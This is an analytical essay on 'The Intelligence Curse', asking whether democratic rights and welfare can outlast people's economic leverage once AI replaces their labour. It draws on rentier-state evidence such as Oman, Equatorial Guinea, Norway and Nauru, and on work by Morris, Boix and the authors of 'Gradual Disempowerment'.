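People with severe disabilities from birth are a cleaner test, because they may never have worked or paid tax. Some cannot vote in practice, and many countries bar some adults under guardianship from voting. Governments still pay for their care. The usual rival explanation is that their parents and siblings can vote. That explains where the leverage comes from, but not why relatives use it this way. A parent who campaigns for a disabled child's care is acting from love or duty, so the motive comes from ideas, or at least from something other than a return on investment.

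Ideas can have independent force without being humane, so much depends on which ideas are in power. The worst counterexample is the Nazi government's killing of patients in German institutions, which began in 1939. Officials used forms to record how well each patient could work. They had gassed about 70,000 people by August 1941, when Hitler halted the gassings amid protests by relatives and clergy, but staff went on killing patients by starvation and drugs. Officials, following the state's ideology, had singled out people who were of no economic use, and those who objected only partly checked the killing.

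### The reply from material incentives

Drago and Laine already address this kind of evidence in their chapter on the social contract. They grant that the Enlightenment mattered, but argue that material incentives "greatly boosted" liberal democracy, and they base this claim on two bodies of work.

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues that a society's values follow from how it gets its energy. Foragers, who own little and move often, tend to favor equality. Farming needs settled land and disciplined labor, so farming societies came to accept kings, lords and the rule of men over women. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, educated workers, and have come to value equality again. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that farming societies with hoes were mostly less patriarchal than those with plows, which put a higher value on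 male upper-body strength.

Morris sums up his view as "each age gets the thought it needs". Several scholars objected in responses printed in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford attacked the phrase as itself ideological. It leaves unclear whose needs are meant, since serfdom suited lords much better than serfs. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out that people who hold a value think it is right. They could hardly hold it in the same way if they came to believe that it merely served a method of capturing energy. Her point doesn't refute Morris's history, but he still has to explain why people find some values convincing and reject others that would be just as useful.

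The other support is *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). It argues that new technology changes which institutions survive competition.

Competition between states can hurt people even when technology makes better lives possible. As an invented example, suppose a state survives only if its strength is within 10 points of the strongest state's. The best existing society has strength 50 and welfare 60. AI then makes possible an automated democracy with strength 65 and welfare 90, and an automated autocracy with strength 80 and welfare 20. If only the democracy were possible, competition would push everyone toward it and welfare would rise to 90. But once somebody builds the autocracy, a state needs a strength of at least 70 to survive, so the democracy fails and welfare drops to 20.

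Drago and Laine take an ancient example from the paper. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it from chariots, which concentrated power. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread out, and economic inequality fell.

Castañeda Garza (2026), in *When technology levels*, tested the idea with archaeological estimates of wealth inequality in ancient settlements. Within the same locality, iron was associated with a Gini coefficient (which runs from 0, perfect equality, to 1) about 0.07 to 0.10 lower. Bronze had no association with inequality. The finding is exploratory and comes mostly from the Iron Age Mediterranean and Britain, but it supports the example's claim about iron and not its claim about bronze.

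The Near East fits the cheap-weapons explanation less well. An article from ASOR, the American Society of Overseas Research, describes accelerating wealth inequality in the region's cities in the first millennium BCE, when iron was already spreading, and suggests that empires contributed by making trade and movement easier. Assyria equipped large armies with iron and remained a monarchy, while Athens had the same metal and became a democracy. Cheap weapons may have made broad political power possible, but other factors determined whether people got it.

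### How much selection can explain

Competition has often favored institutions that were useful to states and bad for most people in them. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013) models the rise of large states as a result of warfare, which favored costly institutions that held large populations together. Most such states were monarchies or empires. Peter Turchin shares Morris's interest in war as a force in social evolution but disagrees with him about the mounted warriors of the steppe. Turchin's *Unproductive War II* connects chariots and cavalry with jumps in the size of the largest empires. None of this contradicts Drago and Laine, who fear that competitiveness and welfare have gone together only for a while.

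The selection argument is weaker at explaining where ideas come from. It can explain why a belief in equal rights spread after it had made some countries rich, but not why the Sheffield cutlers signed their petition. They weren't trying to make Britain more competitive, and they expected to lose by it. Drago and Laine can answer that they don't need to explain the cutlers, because if competition later removes whatever is too great a disadvantage, an idea's origin doesn't affect whether it survives.

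That answer works only if competition is tight. If the margin in the invented example is 15 points instead of 10, both automated societies survive, and people's beliefs can help decide between them. Britain had a wide margin. Its share of world sugar output fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850, but it remained the leading industrial and naval power. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe for the view that competition constrains the large-scale outcome even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a time. That time may be as long as sixty years, which is most of a person's life.

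Selection also requires weaker states to fail or to copy stronger ones, and both can be slow. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains how sovereign territorial states gained an advantage over rival forms of organization, partly because standard weights and measures helped their economies and their wars. These states took centuries to displace city leagues and other rivals. Conquest has rarely wiped out a state since 1945, so selection now depends mostly on imitation. *Technological Change and the International System* argues that states adopt new technology faster when they face more international competition. But they may adopt a rival's technology without adopting its constitution.

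Schools and votes have often come separately. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found in 2021 that governments had usually extended primary schooling to most children before their countries became democratic. China has built an enormous industrial economy with an educated workforce under a single party. Competition gives a state good reasons to teach its people to read and to let some of them start companies. It is much less clear why competition would lead a state to let its people vote the government out, which is the main thing Drago and Laine need their incentives to explain.

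Around the end of 2025, about a year after publishing his original essay, Laine commented on it that institutions are a product of many things, including culture and inertia, but that "a big chunk" is selection for those best at accumulating power. He listed several big open questions, including how true such accounts of selection are, under which AI scenarios they hold, and how a living culture relates to material conditions and the distribution of power. He called these "tough questions" and suggested that anyone who wanted a solution ask him again the following year.

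## Can rights outlast the leverage that helped to win them?

Some governments already get most of their revenue from selling oil, gas or minerals. Many of these rentier states would collect nearly as much if most of their citizens stopped working. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine use them as the main evidence of what states do when they don't need people's work. One of their examples, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a poor test. It has minerals worth over $24 trillion in the ground, while almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But minerals bring in no revenue until someone mines them, and long wars would have impoverished the country anyway.

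### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) offers a better test by comparing two oil-rich autocracies that were both very poor in the 1970s.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
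| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

The comparison somewhat favors Oman, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's boom started only in the mid-1990s. But after about fifteen years of oil money, children in Equatorial Guinea were still more likely to die than children in the region as a whole. President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil wealth to itself.

Oman's oil did little for ordinary people at first because Sultan Said refused to spend the revenue on them. He thought schools would breed rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75% to defense, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. By then, a revolt in the southern region of Dhofar had grown into a campaign to overthrow the monarchy, and a second group soon began attacks in the rest of the country. In July 1970 the sultan's son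 Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Qaboos and the British both believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools in Oman rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In oil-rich states that faced an organized movement to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the next fifteen years than in oil-rich states without such a threat. Education and health care also became less unequal, though results for primary schools were mixed. The benefit doesn't seem to extend to oil-poor states, where rulers had less to spend, or to states facing separatist revolts, which governments can't easily appease with public services such as clinics.

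This is good evidence for the leverage account, but the leverage came from revolt, not work. Omanis got schools and hospitals when the state had no new need for their labor. They didn't get control of the government, because oil let Qaboos offer welfare instead of power. Ideas also played a part. The rebels drew on leftist movements elsewhere in the Arab world, and a charter they helped write in 1966 demanded that people benefit from their own country's resources. But hunger and oppression moved ordinary fighters more than Marxism did.

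Qaboos had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet Oman's welfare state lasted. Qatar's is even harder to explain by a need for labor, because foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce while the generous benefits go to citizens. The ruling family does want citizens' loyalty, and supporting a few hundred thousand people costs little compared with its gas wealth.

### Does oil harm democracy?

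Most statistical studies link resource income to worse health and schooling, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of them wrongly control for income per person, which oil itself raises. Suppose oil lifts a country's income from $2,000 to $20,000 per person. The usual method compares it with countries that reached $20,000 by building industries, which needed good schools to get there. A fairer comparison is with the same country at $2,000. The few studies that try to avoid this flaw find that resources improve health and education on average.

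That is less reassuring about AI than it sounds, because oil often came to poor countries, where even the oil money a selfish ruler didn't keep could improve people's lives. AI would replace wages that people in rich countries already earn.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011, using records going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own pasts. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made countries more autocratic in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit.

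Even scholars who accept the resource curse mean different things by it. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some think oil keeps autocracies in power longer, while others think it makes politics more stable in general. If oil stabilizes whatever regime is already there, existing democracies have less to fear. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, fits this reading. It found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

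### Norway and Nauru

Norway is the usual example. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes this to excellent government, but quotes a caution from the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest bureaucracy, working courts and an attentive press, long before it found oil. A poor autocracy can't easily copy those institutions, but today's rich democracies already have broadly similar ones.

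Norway still needs its people, however, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs nobody. If oil pays for 30% of the budget, much of the other 70% comes from taxes on people's work and spending. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the army drafts both men and women. A government that neglected its people would soon run short of nurses, taxpayers and soldiers.

Nauru, a Pacific island with fewer people than many small towns, comes closer. After independence in 1968, it lived on phosphate mined mostly by foreign workers. Nauruans paid no income tax, and the country had no army, yet it held competitive elections for the roughly three decades that the phosphate lasted. So people can keep the vote for a generation even when the state has little economic or military need for them, although Nauru's politicians also wasted most of the money. But Nauru is a shaky guide to a country of 300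 million, because its ministers governed their own relatives and its leaders couldn't use machines to police the population.

### Why Drago and Laine don't rely on revolt

If the threat of revolt worked in Oman, it might also work on governments that get their revenue from AI. *The Intelligence Curse* gives three objections. A government that buys off rebels still has no other reason to invest in people. It can also withdraw the concessions later, which is the commitment problem from the revolt model. Finally, AI surveillance and drones will make uprisings hopeless.

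The objection that rulers can take concessions back is weaker than it looks. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine rely on for Oman, expect welfare programs to sustain themselves, partly because a ruler who cuts them gives opponents something to unite around. But united opponents are dangerous only if they can act, so the case against relying on revolt depends mostly on whether surveillance and force can stop them.

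Boix (2021) explains in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that a dictator normally can't tell sincere supporters from people who will desert him at the first opportunity. If he can monitor everyone cheaply, he can find the organizers and arrest only them, which costs less than mass repression and angers fewer people. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Boix reports little evidence that digital technology has helped dissidents democratize authoritarian states, though many people expected the internet to help them at least as much as surveillance helps dictators.

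### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine propose strengthening democracy while keeping people economically relevant for as long as possible. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends building AI tools that help people work, ahead of agents that replace them. It also calls for cheap, open models that small firms can adapt, and a ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on company boards. To strengthen democracy, it recommends campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures. It also says governments should prepare for mass unemployment, perhaps with a public fund that pays citizens a share of automated companies' profits, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

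Drago and Laine think that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable", so they want people to stay useful. But they grant that augmenting people's abilities is not "an infinitely durable fix". In the long run they expect human work to matter less and less, and people to live largely by owning and directing AI systems. In one version, each person has an AI agent with detailed knowledge of their judgment and taste. The agent earns money for them, and the state taxes it as that person's income.

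Ownership raises the same problem. A share in an AI company is a legal right, and for someone who can neither strike nor fight, it has value only while courts and officials respect it. If rights collapse once people lose their leverage, this one should collapse too. Drago and Laine could answer that people who physically control their own computers and robots hold real power. That is plausible in a country where many people own such machines, but less so in one where citizens hold legal claims on a few enormous data centers. Their plan also calls for "a culture of noblesse oblige", which is a norm. Their long-run remedy therefore relies on the kind of support that the ideas account describes.

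### Decency, cheap help and the difficulty of taking things away

Some readers of Drago's original post thought it left out human decency. One wrote that $400 would not persuade most legislators to kill someone, even if the victim neither voted nor paid tax and the killer faced no consequences. The same reader mentioned the Covid lockdowns, which protected mainly old people at great cost to businesses that pay tax. Another replied that distance weakens this sort of conscience, since most people would rather buy a $5 T-shirt made by an underpaid child than a $100 one made by a well-paid neighbor. A third cited the 2021 expansion of the US child tax credit, which lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose sharply the next year.

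No legislator had to wish any child harm for that to happen. Decency seems to protect people from murder much better than from neglect, and Drago and Laine mostly predict neglect.

Another reader argued that help will become so cheap that only a few powerful people need to care. Suppose a country earns 100 and it costs 20 to give everyone without work a decent life. If AI raises the country's income to 1,000 and the cost stays the same, the share of income needed falls from 20% to 2%. The reader compared these people to vegans, who care about animals even though animals have no power over them. Vegans have not ended factory farming, but that would require changing what most people eat, whereas one rich donor could feed a city without persuading anyone.

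The weak point is the assumption that the cost stays at 20. People and AI companies both need land and electricity. If the companies bid up the prices, helping people becomes more expensive as the country gets richer. A government in a close race with its rivals might also be reluctant to spend even the 2%, as the argument about selection by competition predicts.

The reader who said that closing a school is harder than never building it also noted that many failed rentier states were poor or badly organized before they found their resource. Keeping people poor is easier than taking away an income they already have. This reader expected governments to pay a relatively small welfare benefit to keep the peace, but a small benefit might not be enough. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) found that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent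 conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. Paying people directly prevented conflict better than giving the money to local governments.

Governments sometimes take back benefits that people have long enjoyed. *Refinancing the Rentier State* describes Gulf oil monarchies that are introducing taxes and cutting subsidies that have supported citizens for generations, despite the political difficulty. The American child tax credit was easier to end because the law already set an expiry date, so its opponents didn't have to repeal it. A benefit that continues until someone repeals it is safer. One pessimistic reader suggested that the powerful could get around resistance to repeal by abandoning one group at a time and promising the rest that they are safe.

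### Gradual disempowerment

All of these replies assume that people will keep caring about one another. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that the economy, the state and culture have served people tolerably well partly because none of them could run without people.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, which influences what companies make. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas, stories and customs, so a way of life that badly harmed its followers tended to die out. AI can take over each of these roles, and then the economy, the state and culture could all keep running without serving people.

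Losses in one area also make losses in the others harder to resist. A company that saves money by replacing staff can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on automation and persuading the public that automation is normal. A government that depends on taxes from such companies has less reason to restrain them. Voters might still object, but many of them may get their news, and much of their companionship, from AI systems run by the same companies. This can happen without anyone planning it, because managers and politicians who hold out for human involvement lose out to rivals who don't.

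Researchers have begun to use and criticize the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part into a flowchart, in which capable AI spreads, displaces people from viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the risk management has to happen late, by controlling how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and his colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, because building AI takes chip factories, power grids and investors' confidence, which a society with mass unemployment and angry voters might not keep supplying. An interruption would give people time,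 but it wouldn't by itself restore their jobs.

### Would norms stop serving people?

The argument about culture is the most direct answer to the ideas account. Even if belief in equal rights can sustain democracy without leverage, something still has to keep people believing, and the belief could fade or change if AI systems write most of what people read and watch.

But human authorship has never guaranteed that norms are humane. People wrote the sermons that defended slavery and made the customs that taught peasants to accept their lords. It mattered more that other people could answer them. The Sheffield cutlers could sign a petition, and Parliament would hear of it. AI could drown out such a petition with machine-written ones, or it could help a few hundred cutlers argue as well as a professional lobbyist.

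People would also still be the audience. A machine-written story that bores everyone won't spread, so culture will have to keep appealing to people as long as they choose what to watch. But it can appeal to them without being good for them, as when they stay up too late scrolling. And if AI systems increasingly pass information to one another, culture will depend less on appealing to people.

Experiments show that AI can change people's beliefs, for better or worse. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with more than 2,000 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, reported that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended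 to make them less accurate. Neither study tested whether people would give up a belief as basic as the equal vote. The results do suggest that a chatbot's effect on beliefs depends heavily on who sets its aims, which makes deliberate steering by owners or governments at least as serious a danger as the slow drift that Kulveit and his colleagues describe.

Norms might also survive if they are built into machines. A developer could in principle make an armed robot that, like some soldiers, refuses to fire on a crowd. Drago doubted this in an exchange with a reader. He expected powerful buyers to want obedient systems, so one that refused to help concentrate power would be hard to sell.

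### Can elections correct the course?

Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies. He thinks a democracy survives when the losers of an election would rather accept the result than fight to overthrow the system. Automation widens the gap between owners and everyone else, which gives owners more to fear from voters. But it also makes the country richer, and a wealthy person minds a given tax less than a struggling one does. Politicians who want to keep their seats also have to respond to voters who lose their jobs. Boix expects this to keep democracy stable if the shock is not too large or abrupt.

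His main evidence is that none of the 69 democracies that collapsed between 1800 and 2007 had an income above $10,000 per person in 1996 dollars. Since then, elected leaders have weakened democracy in Hungary and Turkey, which are not poor countries. More fundamentally, the record can't separate the effect of being rich from the effect of needing people, because apart from oil states, the countries that got rich in those two centuries did so with educated workers. The Gulf monarchies are rich without needing many of their citizens' skills, but they weren't democracies to begin with, so they don't show whether democracy can survive under those conditions.

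Boix also suggests that owners will tolerate democracy more easily because digital know-how can move abroad if taxes get too high. That holds for a model, which anyone with access can copy in hours, but data centers and power plants stay where they are. Their owners may resemble landlords more than software firms, and landlords resisted democracy harder than industrialists did.

He worries most that money will stop elections from working. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. He adds that if AI firms need few workers, they may also stop supporting public spending on schools and health, which used to benefit both employers and voters.

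Boix favors giving every person some capital at birth, which a tax on robots could fund, but only if AI had already created a permanently unemployed class. If rights depend on workers' leverage, ordinary people would by then be least able to insist on this. Drago and Laine want governments to prepare such measures now, even if they never need them.
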